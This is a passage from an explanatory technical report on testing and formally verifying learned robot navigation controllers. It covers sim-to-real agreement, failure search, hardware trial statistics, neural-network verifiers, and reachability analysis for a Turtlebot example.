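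Camera failures had a similar effect. On a map with no obstacles, the PPO policy trained with a working camera reached its goal in all 100 runs. When the image went black within a 3-metre square around the goal, the policy reached the goal in 5 runs and in most of the others stopped at the edge of the square or inside it. A policy trained with blackouts reached the goal in 75 runs by driving in circles until it came across it, which works only if there are no obstacles in the square.

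### From the simulator to the robot

The simulator can be wrong about friction, sensor noise or delays. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) measured how often simulated and physical results agreed. The study used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that followed a taped track using camera images. Its network had learned from 16,048 recorded driving images, not from rewards, and a failure meant leaving the track, not a collision. The tests added patches of noise to the camera image.

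They chose 60 patterns of patches, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track. They ran each pattern twice in simulation and once on the real robot, which gave 120 comparisons:

| | Real robot failed | Real robot stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

Failures in simulation were a reliable warning, since 95% of them also occurred on the real robot. Clean simulated runs were much weaker evidence that the real robot would stay on the track, because 28 of the 59 involved a pattern that made it leave.

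Part of this mismatch may come from differences between the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the real robot less room to recover. The sample also contained far more problem cases than normal driving would. The 28 misses are a poor estimate of simulator error in general, but they do show that a test can pass in simulation and still fail on the physical robot.

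Some researchers combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and use the real results to correct the simulated average. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when real and simulated outcomes are closely correlated, but none when the correlation is near zero.

### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its episodes on easy situations. If a controller fails once in 10,000 episodes, a tester will need about 10,000 on average to see the first failure. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose a more difficult one. For the Turtlebot it could work like this:

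1. Choose a scenario, say a starting position, a target and the positions of three chairs.
2. Run the controller from there to the end of the episode, without further interference.
3. Score how close the run came to failure, for instance by the smallest clearance. Suppose it was 12 centimetres.
4. Move one chair slightly and run the episode again. If the clearance falls to 7 centimetres, keep the new layout and change that one next. If it rises to 20, go back and try a different change.

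The loop continues until the robot hits a chair or the tester's budget runs out. The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether a run passed, which software engineers call an oracle. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, gives the example of a rule that checks whether a spaceship has landed without crashing or running out of fuel. A rule that detects contact with a chair is easy to write, but the scenario must also be fair. A search that can place chairs anywhere will soon box the robot in, which reveals nothing about the controller. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), which applies such a search to obstacle avoidance by four-legged robots, describes realistic test environments and oracles as notoriously hard to design.

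A search can score candidates without simulating each one. Sohail and colleagues' search measured how much the noise patches changed the network's steering on 51 representative images, and favoured patches in the parts of the image that influenced steering most. It ran only the finished patterns in the simulator. In the median run, 70.0% of them made the rover leave the track, compared with 53.85% for a version that placed patches at random and did not build on earlier candidates. The guided search took about 1.6 hours per run, and the random one about an hour. Neither percentage estimates how often the rover would fail in ordinary driving, because both methods deliberately corrupted its camera image.

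Other searches have produced larger gains. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, used a language model to analyze a scenario, predict how it would unfold and propose a harder version. When a scenario was already close to failure, they made small random changes instead, because the language model was poor at fine adjustments. In 2,000 tests of a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, they found 297 collisions, compared with 80 for MDPFuzz, an older search guided by reward. *DreamTest* (2026) used a learned model of the environment to pick promising tests. In a parking task, it found an average of 10.2 distinct failures, while random testing and MDPFuzz each found fewer than one.

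### Why an empty search proves nothing

A reward-guided search can also do worse than random testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared several searches on well-trained policies that failed in fewer than 0.5% of 100,000 random tests. The tasks were standard simulations, not robot navigation: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving a car out of a valley and keeping a humanoid walking. Their method ignores the reward. The tester specifies which starting conditions look hardest, such as a high initial speed, and the program tries those first while spreading its tests as widely as possible.

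The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Lin and colleagues' method | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Car in a valley | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In the pole task, every successful run earned the same reward, so MDPFuzz could not use reward to distinguish near misses from easy successes. In the valley task, low rewards surrounded the failures and guided the search to them. Tests of collision avoidance could have the same problem as the pole task if the reward has no proximity penalty, but scoring runs by their clearance from obstacles avoids it.

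Failures can also occur outside the hardest-looking cases. Lin and colleagues found clusters of failures roughly where they expected them, and isolated failures elsewhere that only broad test coverage detected.

One search used a generative model to propose tests. In 19 of its 20 runs on the valley task, it found no failures in 100,000 tests, while random testing of the same policy found 56 in the same number of tests. The search had concentrated on regions where the policy worked. Applying the 3/*n* formula to one of those 19 runs would give an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, but the rate under random testing was about 0.056%, nearly 19 times as high.

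The formula does not apply because the search did not draw its tests from the distribution the bound covers. A collision found by search proves that the controller can fail and gives the engineers something to fix. If a search finds none, the controller may be safe, or the search may have missed the failures. Gradient attacks, which use the network's weights to look for a single observation that produces a bad output, have the same limitation, whereas complete verification covers every observation in the stated range.

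### Hardware trials by direction of approach

Physical trials avoid the simulator's errors, but researchers can seldom run many of them. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned avoidance on a one-tenth-scale car. They trained the network in simulation to race past 15 other cars, using 170 distance readings across the 90° in front of the car. The reward rose with the throttle and fell with abrupt steering reversals. A crash ended the episode but carried no penalty in the reward. They trained one policy to drive in the same direction as the other cars and another to drive against them.

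Another car approached a model intersection at 1 metre per second, ten times each from the right, from straight ahead and from the left. The comparison planner repeatedly optimised a short stretch of future motion and treated obstacles as if they repelled the car.

| Controller | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7 of 10 avoided | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Policy trained with the traffic | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
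| Policy trained against the traffic | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An overall average would hide how much the result depends on the direction of approach. In trials with approaches from the side, the learned policies did better than the planner by one trial in each case, which is no evidence of a difference. In head-on trials, training against oncoming traffic seems to have helped, but the policy trained that way still crashed in four trials out of ten.

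Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives 95% intervals for ten trials: one success is compatible with a true rate of 2 to 40%, three with 11 to 60%, and six with 31 to 83%. If the planner and the better learned policy were equally good head-on, a gap as large as six successes to one in the policy's favour would occur about 3% of the time, so the policy's advantage is probably real. The gap between the two learned policies, six successes to three, could easily be chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that each reported rate needs about 100 real trials for a margin of ten percentage points.

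Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's poor head-on result to computing time. The planner took 13.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.2 for the network. But if both cars were moving at 1 metre per second, they closed by less than 3 centimetres in 13 milliseconds, which seems too little to explain nine crashes in ten. The planner also used a simplified vehicle model so that it could run in real time, and this may have mattered more.

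### The comparison with classical planners

Defenders of learned controllers point out, correctly, that classical planners can't guarantee collision avoidance in crowds either. The dynamic window approach, for example, is safe only if obstacles stay still while the robot brakes, but people keep walking. In comparisons among moving obstacles, learned controllers have often done better than classical ones, as in the head-on trials and in Garg and colleagues' simulations.

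Results like these support the claim that one controller collides less often than another in the same tests. That may be what a company needs to know if it is going to put robots in a corridor anyway and has to choose between the two. However, the result depends on which controllers are compared and under what conditions. A planner with a better vehicle model might have done well in head-on encounters. In Wisniewski and colleagues' maze, the PPO policy trained with noise did better than the other policy in the noise zone and worse everywhere else, so which one is better depends on the conditions of use.

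The two kinds of controller also lack guarantees in different ways. An engineer can make some of the dynamic window approach's assumptions more accurate, for example by lowering the robot's speed limit where people walk. For the Turtlebot network, a tester first has to find the conditions in which it fails.

Comparing a learned controller with a planner shows little about how many collisions to expect from the learned one. The comparison can give an absolute collision rate only if the planner's rate in service is known and there is reason to think the ratio between the two controllers' rates will be the same there. Otherwise, the learned controller's rate has to be tested directly. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes in fewer than 1% of head-on encounters, a team would need 299 such trials in a row without a crash, however badly the planner did.

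## Proving properties of a single decision

A verifier treats the trained network as a formula and checks whether any input in a specified range can produce a specified bad output. Unlike a test, it does this without running the robot.

### Asking for a counterexample

A verification query combines a range for each input with an output that should not occur. To check that the Turtlebot never drives into an obstacle straight ahead when it has room to turn, an engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the nine inputs and adds the condition that FORWARD gets the highest score. The verifier searches for nine input values that satisfy all these conditions. It reports a counterexample as SAT, for "satisfiable", and a proof that none exists as UNSAT, so SAT means the network violates the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on those values.

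Checking a single decision requires no simulator and no model of the room. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider such checks the most mature class of verification tools for learned policies. The checks also transfer easily between robots. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) gives an example for a robot boat, which must never turn left when certain sensors read short distances to the coastline and the rest are clear.

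### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, the front distance *x* and the side distance *y*, and two actions, forward and turn. Suppose the forward score minus the turn score is

$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y) + 0.1$$

The Turtlebot's hidden layers use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When an obstacle is close in front and the side is clear, *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and *y* between 0.8 and 1.0. The robot drives forward if *D* is above zero, so the question is whether *D* can be above zero anywhere in this range.

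The quickest method is to compute the lowest and highest values of each unit separately. Here *y* − *x* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and *x* + *y* between 0.9 and 1.2. The highest possible *D* is 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the lowest is 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.5. Since 0.1 is above zero, these interval bounds don't settle the question.

Exact reasoning does. Both sums are positive throughout the range, so the ReLUs change nothing and

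$$D = (y - x) - (x + y) + 0.1 = 0.1 - 2x.$$

As *x* is at least 0.1, *D* is at most −0.1, and the robot never drives forward.

The interval method failed because it used *y* = 1.0 in the first unit and *y* = 0.8 in the second, although both units receive the same *y*. Its result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every possible value of *D* and some impossible ones. The range proves safety if all of it lies below zero, but a positive value in it may be one of the impossible ones.

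Splitting the input range reduces the error. If we cut the range of *y* in half and compute bounds for each half, the upper bound on *D* falls to 0, which still allows a tie. With four equal parts, it falls to −0.05 in every part, which proves the property. Splitting the range of *x* would not help, because the part starting at *x* = 0.1 would still have an upper bound on *D* of 0.1. A verifier therefore needs good rules for choosing which input to split.

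The errors are much larger in bigger networks, where each layer adds to the errors of the layer before. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) measured an output that varied by only about 0.009 over the whole input range, for which Neurify, a verifier that uses interval analysis, initially computed a range of 11.

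### Why the cost grows with the network

In the example, neither ReLU could receive a negative number. Now let *y* go down to 0.1, so that *y* − *x* can have either sign, and consider two cases:

- If *y* is at least *x*, the formula is the same as before and *D* is at most −0.1.
- If *y* is less than *x*, the first ReLU gives zero and *D* = 0.1 − (*x* + *y*). Both distances are at least 0.1, so *D* is again at most −0.1.

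Within each case, the formula contains only sums and multiples of the inputs, and standard methods solve such problems quickly. Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with each added ReLU. The Turtlebot network has 32 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, cases. With 64 units per layer instead of 16, there could be up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Amir and colleagues chose the smaller layers partly for this reason, after finding that the smaller network navigated about as well.

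A good verifier skips most combinations because bounds often show that a unit is always positive or always zero in the range, and many of the remaining combinations contradict one another. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

### What current verifiers can handle

Every year, researchers enter their verifiers in a competition with common tasks and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. α,β-CROWN computes a lower and an upper formula for each unit in terms of the inputs, instead of a lowest and a highest number. In the small example, the *y* terms then cancel, so it would find the bound of −0.1 without splitting. When the formulas don't settle a property, it splits the problem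 into cases and tightens the bounds in each, using a graphics processor for speed.

The tool also accepts transformers and convolutional networks, which process images. The 2026 tasks included image classifiers of both kinds, far larger than the Turtlebot network. However, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks built from ReLUs and similar units, while the most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers and other complex designs.

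A camera also makes the property itself hard to state. "The front beam reads less than 18.5 centimetres" is a limit on one number, but there is no comparably simple limit on pixel values that means "a chair is 18 centimetres ahead".

One way to handle larger networks is to accept a weaker result. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues describes PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method that bounds the probability of an unsafe output within a range instead of ruling it out.

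Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so when two outputs are almost equal, a counterexample may pass this check on one computer and fail it on another.

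### Six properties for the Turtlebot

In 2022, Amir and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check each of their 780 Turtlebot controllers for three collision properties and three loop properties, for a total of 4,680 queries.

Each collision property is a single-decision property. This is the query for an obstacle straight ahead:

| Part of the query | Permitted values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
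| Beam straight ahead | 0.135 to 0.185 m | the obstacle is too close for a 5 cm step |
| Other six beams | 0.2 to 1 m | the robot has room to turn |
| Angle to the target | any | the property should hold wherever the target is |
| Distance to the target | 0.2 or more, on the input's scale of 0 to 1 | the robot has not yet arrived |
| Output | FORWARD scores higher than LEFT and RIGHT | this is the behaviour to rule out |

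The lower limit of 0.135 metres reflects the size of the robot, since the lidar sits at its centre. The other two collision queries place the obstacle on the beam 30° to the left or right of centre. According to Amir and colleagues, a robot that violates any of the three collides within two steps.

The loop properties concern a robot that turns on the spot forever. If it turns right and then left, it faces its original direction and gets the same readings as before, so a network without memory will repeat the two turns indefinitely. The query for this alternating loop contains two copies of the network, one for each decision. Two more queries look for 12 consecutive turns in the same direction, which make a full circle. Each needs 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total.

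Linking the copies is easy because each turn shifts the seven readings by one beam, so only one is new. This doesn't work for a step forward, so the loop queries cover only turns.

The collision queries usually took seconds, the alternating loop took minutes, and the full circles took hours. Each query had a 12-hour limit, which about 29% of the full-circle queries reached.

### What the verifier found

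Of the 780 controllers, 752 violated at least one collision property. Only two passed all six checks, both trained with PPO.

| Controllers with a violation, out of 260 per algorithm | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle to the left of centre | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle to the right of centre | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
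| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circles, as a share of queries with an answer | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

All these controllers had the same reward, network layout and minimum success rate, so the reward alone did not determine how they behaved close to obstacles. PPO was the safest algorithm on collisions but did worse than Reinforce on the alternating loop. Of the 125 full circles in the Reinforce controllers, 120 were to the right. Neither of the other algorithms had such a bias.

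Longer training sometimes removed a good property. For each algorithm, the team had trained 52 families of five controllers, which shared a random seed but differed in training time. They found 21 cases for Double DQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO in which one controller passed a full-circle check and a longer-trained one from the same family failed it. The success rate did not reveal these failures, as all the controllers had passed the 96% filter.

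The two controllers that passed every check were not equally useful. Amir and colleagues used repeated queries to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each controller would still drive forward. It was about 0.42 metres for one and 0.88 metres for the other. The more cautious controller might never reach a target in front of a wall, and none of the collision queries would detect this.

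### Comparison with a gradient attack

A gradient attack starts from one input and repeatedly changes each number in it slightly, in the direction that most favours the bad output. Amir and colleagues ran such an attack on all 2,340 collision queries. The attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126.

The attack found nothing in the other 919 queries, although 705 of them had a counterexample. It did worst on Double DQN, where it found 53% of the violations, compared with 58% for PPO and 88% for Reinforce. The verifier found almost the same number of violations for Double DQN and Reinforce, but the attack found 405 for Double DQN and 671 for Reinforce, so anyone relying on the attack to choose an algorithm would have concluded that Double DQN was much safer.

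An attack with more starting points and more steps would probably have narrowed the gap. This one started only from the centre of each range and made 40 changes of 0.01, so it could shift an input by at most 0.4 and could not reach, for example, the most extreme target angles.

Amir and colleagues also ran some of the faulty controllers on a physical Turtlebot, which collided and got stuck in loops as predicted. They present these runs in a video and don't report the number of trials. The runs confirm that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often.

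### How much a counterexample matters

Almost all the controllers failed a basic safety check, even though each had a success rate of at least 96%, because one bad input anywhere in the range is enough to fail it. The success rate depends on the situations that came up in training, and the bad input might combine an unusual target angle with a set of distances that the robot rarely or never meets.

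Amir and colleagues argue that every combination of readings matters because a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles. This is a good reason to include every combination in the query, but it doesn't make them all equally likely. A company that learns of a counterexample knows its controller has a defect, but still has to find out whether the defect will cause accidents.

### What a pass leaves out

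In this study, the verifier counted a violation only if FORWARD outscored the other actions by a set margin, which was larger than 75% of the winning margins in a sample of normal driving. The robot, however, takes the highest-scoring action, whatever the margin. A controller could therefore give FORWARD the highest score by a typical margin in front of an obstacle and still pass. Amir and colleagues chose the margin to make the three algorithms comparable, because their scores differ greatly in scale. But because of this margin, 752 may be an undercount, and nobody has proved that the other 28 controllers always turn away.

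The input range also leaves out a common situation, in which the robot faces a flat wall 15 centimetres away. The beams 30° to either side then read 15/cos 30°, or about 17 centimetres, but the query requires them to read at least 20. It covers flat walls only between about 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres away, and otherwise applies to narrower obstacles such as a chair leg.

A robot can easily get into the missing range. At 19 centimetres from the wall, it may step forward, which takes it to 14 centimetres. None of the three collision properties covers its next decision, which could be another step forward. An engineer who noticed this gap could close it with another query.

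The remaining limits arise because the proof covers only the network's response to one set of readings and assumes those readings are correct. A person can walk into a robot that has correctly decided to turn. Even if every decision satisfies the stated rule, a series of them can lead the robot into a corner where no safe action remains.

### Measuring the share of unsafe inputs

A verifier returns SAT whether one input in a billion is unsafe or half of them are. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this result gives little information about how vulnerable a network is. Several methods therefore measure the violation rate, the share of the input range that produces the forbidden output.

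Suppose the constant in the small example were 0.3 instead of 0.1. Then *D* = 0.3 − 2*x*, and the robot drives forward whenever *x* is below 0.15. An ordinary query might return the single counterexample *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.9. The violation rate is 50%, because half of the range is unsafe.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes how to compute this rate exactly. For each part of the range, the program runs two queries, one for an unsafe input and one for a safe input. If only one kind exists, it records the whole part as safe or unsafe. Otherwise it splits the part and repeats both queries on the pieces. In the example, a single split at *x* = 0.15 is enough. Real networks can need an enormous number of splits, so most practical tools estimate the rate or bound it. All the tools for mapping unsafe regions in the 2026 survey apply to plain feed-forward networks, the type that the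 Turtlebot uses.

Sampling is much faster than proof. The program draws random inputs from the range, runs the network on each and counts the forbidden outputs. If 10,000 samples are all safe, the violation rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. This bound is useful for comparing networks, but the range could still contain an unsafe input.

A violation rate gives every input in the range the same weight, however often the robot encounters it, so it doesn't measure how often the robot collides. If the robot in the example always turned away at 0.18, it would never reach the unsafe half of the range, but its violation rate would still be 50%. Corsi and colleagues make the same point about their own measurements. The rate is more useful for comparing controllers or tracking one controller through training.

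In 2020, Corsi and colleagues tracked the share of safe inputs while training a simulated Turtlebot. The share was high early in training, mostly because the robot hardly moved. Later it rose along with the success rate as the robot learned to navigate. After about 25,000 episodes the share dropped, but the robot still reached its targets. The researchers found that it had started taking shorter paths closer to obstacles. A contact-only penalty encourages this drift towards obstacles, and the success rate did not reveal it.

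### Using violations as a training penalty

A training program can also penalize a dangerous tendency that the violation rate exposes. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) tried this on a simulated Turtlebot with 11 lidar beams. They wrote three properties by hand: the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front, turn left when one is close on the left, or turn right when one is close on the right. The first property allows any reading on the other ten beams, so it covers flat walls.

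When the robot enters a situation that a property covers, the program draws random inputs from that property's range, runs the current network on them, and subtracts the share of forbidden outputs from the reward. An ordinary collision penalty reflects a single crash, while this one also reflects what the network would have done in thousands of similar situations. The penalty shrinks as the network produces fewer forbidden outputs, even if the robot continues to pass close to obstacles, where a proximity penalty would still apply.

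Exact verification would be too slow for this purpose. On ten partly trained networks, the verification tool ProVe took an average of 157 seconds and found a mean violation rate of 76.5%. Estimating the rate from a sample of 100 inputs took 0.05 seconds and gave 76.0%.

The hand-written properties do not cover every collision, so when the robot hits something, the program adds a temporary property that forbids the same action whenever the readings fall within a small range around those at the moment of collision.

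The team tested the best networks in a larger arena with fixed and moving obstacles. The robot could pass through obstacles, and each contact added to its collision cost.

| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO with a limit on expected cost | 2.5 | 18.2 |

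The violation penalty cut the collision cost by 30% compared with the ordinary collision penalty, and it let the robot reach more targets. A robot trained with a limit on expected cost was about as safe as the one trained with the violation penalty, but it reached few targets.

When Marchesini and colleagues verified the trained networks, the violation penalty's effect on the share of unsafe inputs was less clear and consistent than its effect on how often the robot touched obstacles in the test arena. With moving obstacles, the sum of the violation rates for the three properties was 30% lower than with the collision penalty. With fixed obstacles, the sum was only 8% lower, which is well within the variation between training runs, and networks trained with no penalty were only slightly worse.

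### Collecting properties during training

Hand-written properties require the engineer to predict how the robot will fail. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead built the whole set from collisions. Their method, CROP, works in four steps:

1. When the robot collides, the program takes the readings from just before the collision and forms a small range around them. The new property forbids the action that the robot took.
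2. The program compares this property with others for the same action. Two properties count as different if a reading that signals danger in one of them is far from the corresponding reading in the other.
3. If they are similar, it merges them into one range, from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit of each input.
4. It samples 10,000 inputs from the resulting ranges and uses the share of forbidden outputs as the penalty. At the start of each episode, it discards the properties and begins again.

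Merging keeps the number of properties manageable, but a merged range contains combinations of readings that were in neither original range, and the forbidden action may be safe for some of them. Moving obstacles are also a problem because, if a person walks into the robot, the program forbids whatever the robot was doing, even if no other action would have prevented the contact.

The tests used 21 beams around the whole robot and, again, a new arena with obstacles that did not end the episode.

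| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Violation penalty, five hand-written properties | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Limit on expected cost | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The 84.9 for hand-written properties is surprising, since the violation penalty had beaten the ordinary one in the earlier experiments. A likely explanation is that the earlier version also added a property after each collision, while this one apparently relied on the fixed set. With a fixed set, a collision that matches none of the properties brings no penalty. Marchesini and colleagues had found in the earlier work that an unsafe state matched fewer than one hand-written property on average, so collisions must often have gone unpenalized.

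CROP's advantage over the plain collision penalty is much less certain, because the difference between 1.8 and 2.4 is smaller than the variation across CROP's ten training runs. During training in the moving-obstacle arena, CROP's violation rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than that of one of the other methods. This amounts to 11,200 fewer sampled inputs with a forbidden output. The paper equates these with collisions, although the robot did not crash in any of them.

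CROP had a clearer lead when the networks were verified after training. The sum of its violation rates over five hand-written properties was 24% lower than the collision penalty's with moving obstacles and 33% lower with fixed ones. However, none of the average rates was zero, so for each property, every training method had produced some networks that still chose the forbidden action somewhere in the input range.

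## Proving safety over a whole movement

A verifier can prove that the Turtlebot never chooses FORWARD for a certain range of readings. To prove that the robot never collides, the verifier has to follow each action to the next position, the next readings and the next action. This is called closed-loop verification, and it needs much more information than the network's weights.

### How safe decisions can end in a collision

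Suppose a verifier has proved, for every possible reading, that a robot brakes when the obstacle ahead is less than 50 centimetres away. Like the robot in the dynamic window example, it travels at 95 centimetres per second and needs about 90 centimetres to stop. If it drives straight at a wall, it starts braking at 50 centimetres, as the rule requires, and hits the wall at about 63 centimetres per second. It needed to start braking about 90 centimetres from the wall, but the rule did not require braking at that distance.

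Within those 90 centimetres, a robot at full speed that cannot swerve will crash whatever it does. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the set of all such states the losing set in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. A safe controller must keep the robot out of the whole set, including states where it is still well clear of the obstacle.

The simulated Turtlebot moves 5 centimetres at a time and can turn on the spot, so momentum hardly matters, but moving obstacles still make safety hard to prove. A person who walks faster than the robot can catch it from any starting position, given enough time and open space. If the proof allows for such a pursuit, every state belongs to the losing set and no controller can be proved safe. The proof therefore has to restrict how people move, for example by assuming that they stop half a metre from the robot, and it does not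 cover people who keep walking.

### What the proof has to assume

A closed-loop proof needs five things besides the network:

- A motion model gives the next position for each action. For the Turtlebot, this could be 5 centimetres forward or 30° of rotation, with a margin for slipping wheels.
- A sensor model gives the readings that the robot could receive at each position, including noise.
- Assumptions about obstacles state where they can be, how large they are and how fast they can move.
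- A set of starting states might contain every position at least 30 centimetres from a wall, with any heading.
- A time horizon sets how long the robot has to stay safe, for example 100 steps.

The result means that the robot does not collide within the horizon from any of the starting states, provided the models and assumptions are correct.

Sometimes the proof holds without a time limit. This happens when every state the robot could be in after a step was already possible before it, because further steps then cannot lead to new states.

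### Forward reachability

Forward reachability begins with the starting states and computes where the robot could be after each step. For the Turtlebot it would work like this:

1. Describe the starting states as a box, which is a range for each variable, here the two coordinates of the position and the heading.
2. Use the sensor model to compute the range of each lidar reading over the whole box.
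3. Bound the network's scores over those readings, as in the proof of a single decision, to find every action that the robot might take.
4. Apply the motion model to the box for each of these actions, and enclose the results in new boxes. Include the positions that the robot passes through on the way, because it could clip a corner between two decisions.
5. Check whether any box overlaps an obstacle. If none does, return to the second item with the new boxes, and continue until the time horizon.

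Together, the boxes over-approximate the reachable set, so if none of them touches an obstacle, the robot cannot touch one either. If a box does overlap an obstacle, the warning may be false.

Tools allow for this uncertainty because the exact set is generally infeasible to compute for neural networks and nonlinear motion, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The Turtlebot's discrete actions add another difficulty. If FORWARD has the highest score in one part of a box and LEFT in another, the program has to follow both. Ten consecutive steps like this can turn one box into 1,024. Merging neighbouring boxes keeps the number down but adds more states the robot can't reach.

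### A false warning after three steps

Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a wall, and its controller sets its speed in metres per second equal to its distance in metres, so that it slows down as it approaches. Each step lasts half a second. With distance *x* and speed *v*, the next distance is

$$x' = x - 0.5\,v.$$

Since *v* equals *x*, the distance halves at every step and never reaches zero.

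Now suppose the verifier stores one range for the distance and one for the speed, without recording that the two are equal. The lowest possible distance after the first step is the lowest starting distance minus half the highest speed, or 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The highest is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The verifier uses the range 0.4 to 0.7 for both variables in the next step and continues in the same way.

| Step | True distance (m) | Computed range (m) |
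|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.475 |

A negative distance means that the robot has hit the wall, so the verifier reports a possible collision at step three. The distance of −0.2 comes from a robot 5 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.5 metres per second, but the controller would choose that speed only at 50 centimetres.

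The true range halves in width with each step, while the computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide. Splitting the starting range helps, as it did for single decisions, but the number of parts needed roughly triples with each further step. Ruling out a collision at step three takes three equal parts, at step four nine, at step five 25 and at step ten about 5,900.

### Keeping the error small

A verifier can get tighter bounds by recording how the variables depend on each other. If it stores the speed as "equal to *x*", it can simplify *x* − 0.5*x* to 0.5*x* and get the exact answer. Real controllers are more complicated, but α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to the units of a network. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) extends it over time by treating 100 steps of the controller and robot as one formula and bounding it as a whole.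 This gives tighter results than enclosing the states in a new box after every step, but takes more computation.

Boxes cause another error when the robot turns. If the verifier describes an obstacle's position relative to the robot, a 30° turn rotates the range of possible positions by 30°, and the verifier must enclose the rotated range in a new upright box. The smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 30° is 1.37 times as wide. After 12 such turns on the spot, the Turtlebot faces its original direction and the true range is the same as at the start, but the box is 42 times as wide.

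Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. According to Manganaris and colleagues, it made many early tools for neural-network controllers too imprecise, and later tools replaced boxes with more flexible shapes or with polynomials. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) use linear or nearly linear formulas, plus a range for the remaining error. They also penalize large computed sets during training to make the network easier to verify, but they note that errors can still build up over long horizons.

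Another approach is to prove that every step keeps the robot safe, which removes the need to follow the sets. In the example, a positive distance is always followed by a positive distance, because half of a positive number is positive, so the robot never hits the wall from any starting distance. For more complicated systems, researchers look for a barrier function, which is negative at every starting state and positive at every collision. If they can also prove that the function never goes from negative to positive as the robot moves, the robot never collides. A verifier can check this one step at a time, and Li and colleagues show how to formulate the check for α,β-CROWN.

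Finding such a function is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network for this, but Manganaris and colleagues warn that training alone does not guarantee that the network meets the conditions everywhere.

### Working backwards from a collision

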